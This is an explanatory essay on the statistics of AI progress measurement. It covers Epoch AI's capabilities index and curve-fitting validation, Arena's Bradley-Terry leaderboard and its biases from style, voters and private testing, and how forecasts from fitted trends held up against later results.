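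### Eight curves on four series

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked again for a change of pace, using more data series and fitting more curve shapes. The series were its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two new indices.

The mathematics index combines results on single questions from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and two sets of competition problems. Each question has its own difficulty and slope, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 130 and 150 again. It built the WeirdML index in a similar way, after correcting each raw score for guessing and for problems on which nobody can reach 100%:

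corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

If guessing gives 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

Epoch fitted eight curves to every series, where t is the time since the first observation:

| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one pace for each type of model |
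| Piecewise line | a line with one breakpoint if BIC favours it | may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | rises |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

The two lines of the reasoning split don't have to meet, unlike the segments of the bent line in the first analysis, so they can represent a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. For METR's series, Epoch had already taken logarithms of the horizons, so the exponential curve represents horizons that grow faster than exponentially.

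### Judging a curve by what it predicts

BIC scores a curve by how well it fits the data used to draw it. In the April report, Epoch instead ranked the curves by how well they predicted later systems, a method known as expanding-window validation. The analyst fits every curve to the earliest few points, records how far each curve misses the later ones, adds the next point, and repeats until the data run out.

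The index values published in September 2026 illustrate this for a straight line. By June 2024 five systems since GPT-4 had set records, and a least-squares line through them rises by only 2.3 points a year. Within six months, o1-mini and o1 set two more. The line predicts ratings of 129.2 and 129.8 for them, but their actual ratings are 136.6 and 142.7, so the errors are 7.4 and 12.9 points. Epoch combines such errors by taking the square root of their average square, which gives 10.5 here. Adding o1-mini to the fit raises the slope to 5.1 points a year and reduces the error for o1 to 9.5.

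Epoch calculated errors for the next record alone and for all records within three, six, nine and 12 months. It chose six months as the main measure because a shorter period would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave few forecasts to check. It made this choice before comparing the curves, so it could not pick whichever period favoured the conclusion it expected.

The answer could also depend on what counts as a data point, so Epoch prepared every series in four ways. The first is the frontier series. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third gives the best available rating on each day, and the fourth gives a daily value from straight lines drawn between consecutive records.

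The third method's daily values stop a burst of releases from dominating the result, but they introduce a bias. Between releases, the best available rating stays flat while the underlying trend keeps rising. If the trend rises by 10 points a year and companies release one system a year, the daily value lags the trend by an average of 5 points. With monthly releases, the average lag is 0.4 points. A switch from yearly to monthly releases would therefore add 4.6 points to the daily series even if the trend did not change. Drawing lines between the records avoids this bias.

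Daily values also make a small dataset look large. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, so one system accounts for 352 daily values. For this reason, Epoch's stability check removes whole blocks of days. It finds the curve with the smallest six-month error, then drops each observation in turn, or each consecutive 10% of the days, and checks whether another curve would have had a smaller error. Any curve that does better than the original in at least 5% of these trials is added to a set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 records or fewer, a single system can be enough to add a second curve. Epoch describes the procedure as approximate, and a curve's inclusion in the set doesn't give the probability that it is right.

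Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on the capabilities index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, and the broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. The reasoning split did best across the three series. It put reasoning models on a higher line that rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each series, so the report doesn't establish how fast progress is now or whether it is still speeding up.

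### The series that did not speed up

A single straight line made the best predictions on WeirdML. Epoch's main explanation is that the test restricts systems unusually tightly. Systems get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and AI companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with these limits. If this is right, the acceleration elsewhere partly reflects what the companies chose to train their systems to do.

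The other explanation is that the series is too short. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If five records, spread evenly over that year, scattered around a line by 3 points, the standard error of the slope would be 3.8 points a year. If the true pace then doubled from 7 to 14 points a year, the difference would be less than two standard errors, even if we knew the later pace exactly.

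Epoch's validation also started late for this series. The first training window ran to January 2025, after o1's release, so the validation didn't test whether the curves could predict the arrival of reasoning models. The WeirdML result is therefore compatible with both steady progress and a moderate acceleration. It is a reason not to assume that every skill sped up, but only weak evidence that the skill WeirdML measures didn't.

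### Separate lines for reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI applied the reasoning split to its index alone. The line through 13 record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line through 10 other record-setting models rises by 6. Epoch's rough early estimate is that 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months.

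The jump between the lines is easier to establish than the change in slope, because it appears among systems released at almost the same time. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024, six days after Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model without reasoning at that point. Their ratings are 142.7 and 135.2, and the 90% intervals don't overlap. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are an even closer comparison, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason. R1 came out 25 days later and rates 6.6 points higher, and these intervals don't overlap either.

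A jump in September 2024 could also explain the puzzling April 2024 bend in the first analysis. Epoch's two lines meet in early February 2024 when extended backwards from September. A fit whose two parts must join can't jump, so it has to bend upwards early to reach the higher line in time.

The slope of 6 points a year is much less secure. GPT-4 is the earliest of the 10 models on that line, and it came out almost a year before the next one, so it has a strong influence on the slope. Refitting the line to Epoch's published values gives these results:

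| Record-setters without reasoning | Points a year |
|---|---|
| All 10, as in Epoch's analysis | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 moved to the bottom of its 90% interval | 8.8 |
| GPT-4 left out | 10.8 |

Without GPT-4 in the data, reasoning models progress only about 1.3 times as fast as other models, instead of more than twice as fast. Dropping o1-mini, the earliest point on the reasoning line, has a far smaller effect, changing that line's slope only from 14.2 to 13.9.

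There is no good reason to exclude GPT-4, which was the best system for most of a year. But the result shows that the models without reasoning did not improve at a constant 6 points a year. Their best rating rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. Progress may have sped up before the first reasoning model, or GPT-4 may have been unusually strong for its time and made 2023 look slow. An error in GPT-4's rating could also explain part of the difference. Each of these explanations weakens the case that reasoning alone more than doubled the pace.

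### Sorting systems after seeing the data

Epoch sorted the systems already knowing that ratings had risen quickly after o1, so the split carries the same risk as a starting date chosen after looking at the chart. Expanding-window validation only partly protects against this, because it tests the split on the same later data that suggested it.

The grouping has better support than an arbitrary one. Buyers could tell from a model's description at release whether it was a reasoning model, and the comparison of V3 with R1 shows a direct effect. But Epoch's rule mostly sorts by date. It counts all but seven named models up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, and every later model as reasoning. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025 without a long reasoning phase, therefore falls into the reasoning group. Its rating of 140.6 would have set a record among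 non-reasoning models, 3 points above GPT-4.5.

As a result, the two lines overlap for less than six months. The slope of 6 describes 2023 and 2024, and the slope of 14 describes late 2024 to mid-2026, so anything else that changed between those periods would also appear as an effect of reasoning, as the April report acknowledges. Around the same time, companies began to use more reinforcement learning in training and more computing power when models answered questions.

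Records set after the April report offer a fairer test, but there were only two by September. A line through the earlier reasoning records predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5, while a single line through all the records since GPT-4 predicts 158.5 and 160.2. GPT-5.5 Pro was actually rated 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 was rated 162.5. The reasoning line is closer by only about a point each time, so these two ratings are weak evidence for choosing between the accounts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, above the earlier reasoning trend.

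### Mathematics and programming

The three series that sped up overlap heavily. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's mathematics index are also in the general index. METR's tasks are separate but consist largely of software work, which the general index also covers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on skills whose results are harder to check automatically.

Witkin's objection to METR's comparison of domains applies here too. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared fault in measurement could explain why the capabilities index and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024. One such fault would be heavier training for benchmarks that year.

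Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks whose results AI companies publish and from benchmarks they don't report. Systems rated 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, or about 3 index points, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large. If the gap had built up over two years, it would have added about 1.4 points a year to the slope, whereas the first analysis found an increase of 7 points a year. Training for particular benchmarks would therefore explain only about a fifth of the acceleration. It could explain more if it also raised scores on the unreported benchmarks, which is possible because both groups contain many similar problems.

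The speed-up may also depend on the shape of the formula. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. Refitting both versions and comparing the change in slope over time would show whether the choice matters. Another check would be to rate each system only on benchmarks older than itself, since their designers could not have adapted them to that system's strengths.

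There is little long-run data on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-rated models on its index. One test can't show whether progress at this work has sped up, but it does show that a model can have a record rating on the index and still do poorly at a job. There is good evidence that AI progress sped up on tests of mathematics and programming, but these series don't show whether it sped up in general.

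### How soon an acceleration would show

Epoch also wants to use the index as an early warning if AI begins to speed up its own development. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, for which they knew the true capabilities. In a typical simulation, 600 systems appear at random dates over ten years. Their capabilities rise at a constant rate until the start of 2027, when the rate suddenly doubles, quadruples or rises eightfold. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. The researchers score each system on a random quarter of the benchmarks and keep only scores between 5% and 95%.

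They then fitted the index to these scores without using the true capabilities. They fitted a line with one breakpoint to the record-setting systems and counted an acceleration as detected when the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a chosen factor. With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all systems accelerated.

Noise affected the detection delay most. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all systems sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

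The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If the pace had doubled in 100 of 1,000 cases and the method caught every doubling, it would raise 100 correct alarms and, at the 38% rate, 342 false ones. Only 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

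On the real data, the same method found a breakpoint in April 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under their threshold of two. Including data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to about 1.7. The first analysis, which confirmed the speed-up with a different test, used data up to December 2025, about 20 months after the supposed breakpoint.

Real conditions are harder than the simulated ones. Testers don't choose benchmarks at random, and they often publish results weeks or months after a release. An unlucky set of benchmarks can shift many ratings in the same direction, whereas the simulated errors in capability are independent. The simulated change is also sudden, and Epoch AI concedes that a real acceleration might be more continuous. If the pace jumped from 14 to 28 points a year, the index would be 3.5 points above its old trend after three months. If the pace instead climbed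 steadily to 28 over two years, the index would be only 0.2 points above the old trend after three months and would take a year to get 3.5 points ahead.

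## Arena ratings: a scale set by changing opponents and voters

Arena ratings depend on what people prefer, while Epoch's index and METR's time horizon depend on tasks that someone can mark. A visitor to the website Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous AI systems. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and sees the systems' names only afterwards. The research group LMSYS opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and it took its present name in January 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

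On 22 November 2026, the leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 427 systems and 9.2 million votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points. Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026) gives the top rating in March as 1,502. The opponents, the voters and the calculation all changed between those dates, and each change can move the scale. If both ratings were on the same scale, the 25-point rise would mean that voters prefer the new leader to the old one about 54% of the time.

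### From a gap to a win rate

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system one rating, R, and predicts

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, A should win 1/(1 + 0.56) of the votes, or 64%. This is the logistic curve again, with 10 instead of e and a different unit.

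| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated system |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-ranked system, Gemini 4 Argon, by 7 points, so voters should prefer Carbon 51% of the time. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026) lists 95% intervals from October of ±9.4 points for Carbon and ±6.6 for Argon, so the lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. Arena therefore now publishes a "rank spread" with each rating, which gives the best and worst ranks the system could have, given all the confidence intervals.

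The formula contains only the difference between two ratings, so the votes can't determine the overall level of the scale. As in item response theory, that level is a convention. Arena multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation".

The choice of level matters when someone plots ratings over time. For example, a site might always keep the average rating at 1,000 and have three systems, rated 900, 1,000 and 1,100. A new system then arrives that is 200 points better than the best of them. To keep the average at 1,000, the site has to lower every rating by 75 points, so the former leader drops from 1,100 to 1,025 and the newcomer enters at 1,225. The top rating has risen by only 125 points, although the new leader is 200 points better than the old one.

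### Elo ratings and the order of games

The site's first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), used the Elo rating system from chess. LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B led with 1,169 points and now ranks 393rd.

Elo uses the same win-rate formula but updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much each game changes the ratings. *Style Over Substance* (2023), an early comparison of language models, used K = 32. With that value, suppose A and B start with equal ratings and each win ten of 20 games. If A wins the first ten and loses the last ten, it finishes about 130 points behind B, but if the order is reversed, it finishes about 130 points ahead.

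Chess players improve and decline, so it makes sense for recent games to count more. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't change, so the order of votes only adds noise to its rating. *Style Over Substance* averaged the ratings over 10,000 random orders to reduce this noise. In December 2023, LMSYS replaced Elo with a joint Bradley-Terry fit, which finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely. An early vote then counts as much as a late one, and A and B in the example get equal ratings.

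A joint fit also compares systems that were never matched against each other. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. A refit places new systems on the same scale as old ones through the opponents they share, so new opponents are not a problem in themselves.

Arena ratings rely on one number per system being enough to predict every pairing. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. Such versions differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those details. The ratings therefore understate how often voters prefer a company's upgrade to the version before it. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

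### New voters and new prompts

As the first section explained, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that voters increasingly rejected both answers from the same unaltered systems. When they did pick a winner, they chose the stronger system in the pair 66.5% of the time from January to August 2024, with no upward or downward trend.

That is good evidence that relative ratings are more stable than verdicts on a single answer, but the 95% interval still allows a change of 1.9 percentage points in either direction over those seven months. For a pair with a 66.5% win rate, that is about 15 rating points, the same as today's gap between first and third place. The stronger system's share also fell by up to 9.4 percentage points during 2023, although that figure comes from few votes on a small set of early models.

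Harsher voting can also narrow the gaps between ratings by producing more "both are bad" votes. This happens if the fit counts such a vote as half a win for each system, as Elo counts a draw. If a system wins two thirds of the votes that have a winner, and the share of votes with a winner falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the change in 2024, its lead shrinks from 83 points to 66 even though voters' preferences haven't changed. Ratings calculated without ties had a correlation of 0.999 with the study's main ratings, but shrinking all the gaps by the same proportion wouldn't change the correlation.

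The prompts have changed too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time in English but only 40% of the time in other languages. A's lead would fall from 91 points with the April 2023 mix to 49 with the January 2025 mix.

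A joint refit can't correct for changes in what people ask, because it averages over all the prompts they submitted. An analyst could fit each language separately and combine the results in fixed proportions, but this requires enough votes for every system in every language.

### Retired systems

The problem is worse when old systems leave the site, because their ratings then depend entirely on old voters and prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public systems had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

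In one simulation, four systems competed on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of one kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the other. One system, D, lost 90% of its battles against B on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D left halfway through, the final ranking of all four systems differed from the ranking with D present throughout. D's rating stayed too low because it left before the second task became common, and its earlier losses inflated B's rating.

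Retiring enough systems can leave two groups with no battles between them. The votes then provide no information about the gap between the groups, so the fit has no unique solution and ratings can't be compared across the groups.

Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to battles between systems that appear rarely. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, states that this keeps the ratings unbiased however often the site shows each system. Reweighting corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how today's voters would judge systems they no longer see, such as those on the public list of retired systems that the policy now includes. To measure that, Arena would have to keep some old, unaltered systems in regular use.

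### Style control and other changes of method

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features of the answers to the fit: their length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form,

log-odds that A wins = rating difference + b × style difference

The computer estimates b and the ratings together from all the votes. If A wins 60% of its battles with B, its lead is 70 points. If A's answers are longer, and length accounts for 40 of those points under the fitted b, A's lead falls to 30 points, which corresponds to a 54% win rate when the two answers have the same style.

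The effect was large enough to reorder the leaderboard. Arena reports that the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Neither version of the ratings is fully correct, because some long answers win by containing more useful information, and the regression can't fully separate that from voters' preference for length itself.

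Style control is now the default view, and it is only one of several changes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates the others:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Stricter removal of repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes; new weights for rarely shown systems |
| September 2025 | A filter for users with anomalous voting patterns |
| January 2026 | A new data pipeline that applies the filters more consistently |
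| May 2026 | Votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles |

The last change introduced longer, harder prompts and two new biases. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and systems from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. Every new vote has a winner, so if ties count as half a win, adding these votes would also widen the gaps between systems.

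Changes of method are the easiest to correct for, because anyone with all the votes can apply a single method to the whole history. But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can do this only for some periods. Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards, in which the mean rating of the top five rises from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. If taken literally, a 500-point gap would mean that the later leaders beat the earlier ones 95% of the time. However, the series joins Elo ratings to later ratings from several versions of the Bradley-Terry fit, so its slope is only a rough guide to the rate of improvement.

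### Publishing the best of several results

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, so a company could test many variants and publish only the rating of the best. Singh and colleagues combined public and private records of about two million battles with 5,800 that they collected between January and March 2025. In that sample they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

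This raises the published rating even if all the variants are equally good, for the same reason that selecting record-setters does. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the company can expect to publish a rating about 15 points too high.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best rating |
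|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tested the lower end of this table on the real site by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other systems ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the intervals overlap. They do, and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a company that chooses the higher score gains from luck of this size. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of 2.2 standard errors.

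The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. LMArena objected that a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. The paper's main text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 for ten. LMArena estimates 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is correct if the variants are equally good. If 36% of votes have no winner and count as half a win, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 50 ratings is then 11 points too high on average.

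If the variants differ in quality, the best score partly reflects that quality as well as luck. For example, if ten variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each is measured with a standard error of 10, the best score will be about 22 points above the average variant, half from luck and half from real quality. New votes gradually remove the part due to luck. If the site pools old and new votes, a bias of 15 points falls to about 4 once three quarters of the votes are new. Since September 2025 the site has marked the rating of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after the release.

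Collecting more new votes does not remove the other half, and LMArena sees no reason to remove it because it thinks a test should help companies find their best model. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for other purposes. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 version tested on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

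### Unequal access to the votes

Companies also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also said that open models account for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the gap between these figures comes from different definitions of "open". The 8.8% covers only models whose developers release more than the weights, and adding the 29.7% for models released as weights only brings the total close to LMArena's figure.

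To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one model with different amounts of it and compared them with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the 70% copy scored 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% of the copy without Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training can improve answers to Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge. It doesn't show how many Arena points a company could gain because, as LMArena pointed out, a language model judged the answers instead of people.

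Neither advantage changes the slope of a trend line if it stays constant. If the leading companies had always tested ten variants, all the top ratings would be too high by a similar amount. The slope becomes too steep when the practice spreads. Going from one variant to 27 within a year would add 20 points if the standard error is 10, almost as much as the top rating rose between March and November 2026.

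### What a rise in the top rating means

The top rating was 1,440 in about April 2025, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, and 1,527 in November 2026. The 87-point difference has no clear meaning, because the first rating is from before style control became the default and the second includes it.

Taking both ratings from one leaderboard is safer. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 led MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Its strongest version has 1,503 points on the November leaderboard, 24 fewer than the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if we treat Opus's rating as exact, the uncertainty in Carbon's rating means the gap could range from about 15 to 33 points. If the Bradley-Terry odds hold for this pair, voters on the site would choose Carbon over Opus between 52% and 55% of the time.

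That gain is small for a period in which other ratings rose quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two highest-rated systems on Epoch's index, has 1,502 points on Arena, one fewer than Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 scored problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and joined Arena's leaderboard in September, but no OpenAI model is in the top 15. Arena describes the ranking as a test of "everyday chat", and a model that can prove a difficult theorem may have little advantage when someone asks for a recipe. If two systems both answer such a request well, the vote depends mainly on taste, and the win rate stays near 50% even if one system is much better at harder work.

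## Forecasts from fitted trends, checked against later results

Epoch AI extended its trend for reasoning models, using data downloaded on 1 September 2026, and forecast that a record-setting system released on 12 November would rate 168.0 on its capabilities index, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.05. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that November. Because 174 is a rounded score, the exact value could be inside the interval or just above it. Epoch also changed how it calculates the index between the forecast and this result.

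### How Epoch built the interval

The central forecast is a five-month extension of the least-squares line through 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The interval combines two kinds of error. The ratings are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the whole index 500 times with a bootstrap and fits a new trend line to each version. Individual systems would also scatter around the trend line even if the line were correct. To include this scatter, Epoch centers a bell-shaped curve (Student's t distribution) on each of the 500 lines at the chosen date, with a width based on the scatter around that line. It then averages the 500 curves and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the result as the interval's endpoints.

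Most of the width of Epoch's interval comes from uncertainty in the ratings. The published ratings have a standard deviation of 1.16 points around their fitted line, and that scatter alone would give an interval of about ±2.1 points. Epoch's interval extends 3.5 points below the line and 6.0 above it. The upper side is probably longer because the intervals for recent record-setters' ratings also extend further up than down.

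Epoch's formula treats each of the 500 lines as exact, although 13 data points can't determine a slope exactly. Allowing for this would widen the part of the uncertainty due to scatter from ±2.1 to ±2.5 points. The formula's assumption that the trend stays straight matters more.

### Whether 174 was a hit

Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, as does Epoch's newsletter. But the forecast predates the Bayesian version of the index, so it may be on a different scale from that score. Globaia gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch's September table gives it 126.2. Globaia may have confused this version with the June 2023 one, which the September table puts at 121.9. If it didn't, the new method roughly doubled the distance between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stays fixed at 130.

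The other fixed point is GPT-5 at 150, and Fable 5.2 is 24 points above it, at 174. If the new method stretched distances above GPT-5 by 20%, Fable 5.2 would have rated 170 on the old scale, close to the forecast. If it compressed them by 20%, the old rating would have been 180, far outside the interval. The forecast can't be judged against the 174 rating until someone recalculates the 13 earlier ratings with the new method and refits the line.

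Even one clear miss would be weak evidence against the method, because one result in ten should fall outside a 90% interval. Ten independent forecasts would be more informative. Seven or fewer of the results would fall inside their intervals only 7% of the time if the intervals were correct, but 62% of the time if each interval had only a 70% chance of containing the result.

### A fixed line or a random walk

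Suppose a new system rates three points above the trend. If progress follows a fixed line, the three points are a passing error, perhaps due to a favourable set of tests, and the next system should be back on the line. But the company may have found a better training method that all later systems inherit. Then the gain is permanent, and the next forecast should start from the new rating. Statisticians call a series made of such permanent steps a random walk, and one that also tends to rise is a random walk with drift:

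fixed line: rating = a + b × date + error

random walk: new rating = old rating + b × time + jump

Epoch's 13 ratings give similar slopes under a fixed line and a random walk, but very different standard errors. The fixed line rises by 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6. For the random walk, the best estimate of the drift uses only the first and last ratings, 136.64 and 162.48, which are 1.74 years apart. The estimate is 25.84/1.74, or 14.9 points a year. The ratings in between affect only the estimated size of the jumps, which add up to a standard deviation of 4.6 points over a year. The standard error of the drift is 4.6/√1.74, or 3.5 points a year.

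The random walk's standard error is larger because its errors accumulate. When ratings scatter around a fixed line, each new system adds independent evidence about the slope. In a random walk, an early jump raises every later rating, so adding more systems within the same 21 months barely improves the estimate of the drift. Only a longer series makes that estimate much more precise.

The difference in uncertainty grows as the forecast extends further ahead. For a system released a year after Fable 5, the 90% interval is ±2.9 points with the fixed line and ±10.4 with the random walk. Ordinary regression software assumes the fixed line, so its small standard error can make a trend seem much more reliable than it is.

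### Separating noise from lasting jumps

The truth is probably a mixture, which a state-space model can represent. It separates the rating that testers observe from an underlying level that they can't observe directly:

rating = level + noise

new level = old level + drift × time + jump

Noise affects only one rating, while a jump carries over to every later level. The model becomes the fixed line if there are no jumps and the random walk if there is no noise. The fit uses the amounts of noise and jump that make the observed ratings most likely.

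The correlation between neighbouring steps helps distinguish noise from jumps. If noise makes one rating too high, the step up to it is too large and the next step is too small, so neighbouring steps tend to deviate in opposite directions. Jumps don't cause this pattern. After subtracting the drift, the correlation should be about −0.5 if all the variation is noise and about 0 if it is all jumps.

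In Epoch's series this correlation is −0.57, which favours noise. But with 12 steps its standard error is about 0.3, so it is only two standard errors from zero. The test is also imperfect because a series of record-setters can never fall. A model in which noise and the jumps between records are about equally large fits the 13 points roughly as well as the fixed line does.

When a new rating arrives, the model updates its estimate of the level with a rule called the Kalman filter:

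new level = forecast + K × (rating − forecast)

K is the share of the forecast's variance that comes from uncertainty about the level rather than from noise in the new rating. The table applies the rule to a rating of 174 on 12 November, assuming the scale hadn't changed.

| Cause of the variation | Points a year (standard error) | 90% interval for 12 November | K | Level after a rating of 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
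| Noise only (fixed line) | 14.2 (0.6) | 165.5–170.5 | 0.33 | 170 |
| Noise and jumps about equal | 14.7 (1.8) | 165.3–172.6 | 0.83 | 173 |
| Jumps only (random walk) | 14.9 (3.5) | 162.8–174.9 | 1 | 174 |

The chance of a rating of 174 or more is less than 0.1% with the fixed line, about 1.5% with the mixture and 8% with the random walk. So if the scale is comparable, the November result is evidence against a fixed line with small errors. The pace may have changed, or AI progress may just come in larger jumps than the fixed line allows.

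Epoch's bootstrap could improve the model by providing a separate estimate of the noise. Fable 5's interval implies a standard error of about 2 points, more than the 1.16-point scatter around the line. The scatter can be smaller because systems scored on the same tests share some errors, which move neighbouring ratings together. A state-space model that doesn't account for shared errors would treat some of them as real changes in level.

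### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to 15 to 40 hours. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had rated at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because the pace might have increased recently.

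The forecast depended mostly on which of METR's doubling times she chose. Opus 4.5 came out 402 days before the end of 2026, so five hours would grow as follows:

| Doubling time | Systems and tasks behind it | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Since 2019, first estimate | 19 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, old tasks | 27 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, tasks of January 2026 | 42 hours |
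| 89 days | Since 2024, tasks of January 2026 | 114 hours |

METR published the last two figures two weeks after Cotra made her forecast.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks after the forecast. Its estimated horizon of about 12 hours meant that more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected by December had already happened. On 5 March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure them. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and also relied on Opus 4.6's successes on METR's longest tasks and on reports of AI agents writing a C compiler and porting a large game. A bell curve fitted to the logarithms of her January range puts the chance of a horizon above 100 hours at about 1%.

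According to the press report, recent systems have reached about 40 hours, or a human working week. That is at the upper end of her January range and well below her March guess, but the rough interval for the figure, 21 to 138 hours, includes both her January median and horizons above 100 hours. METR also replaced its tasks in November, so the result comes from a different test than the one she had in mind. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

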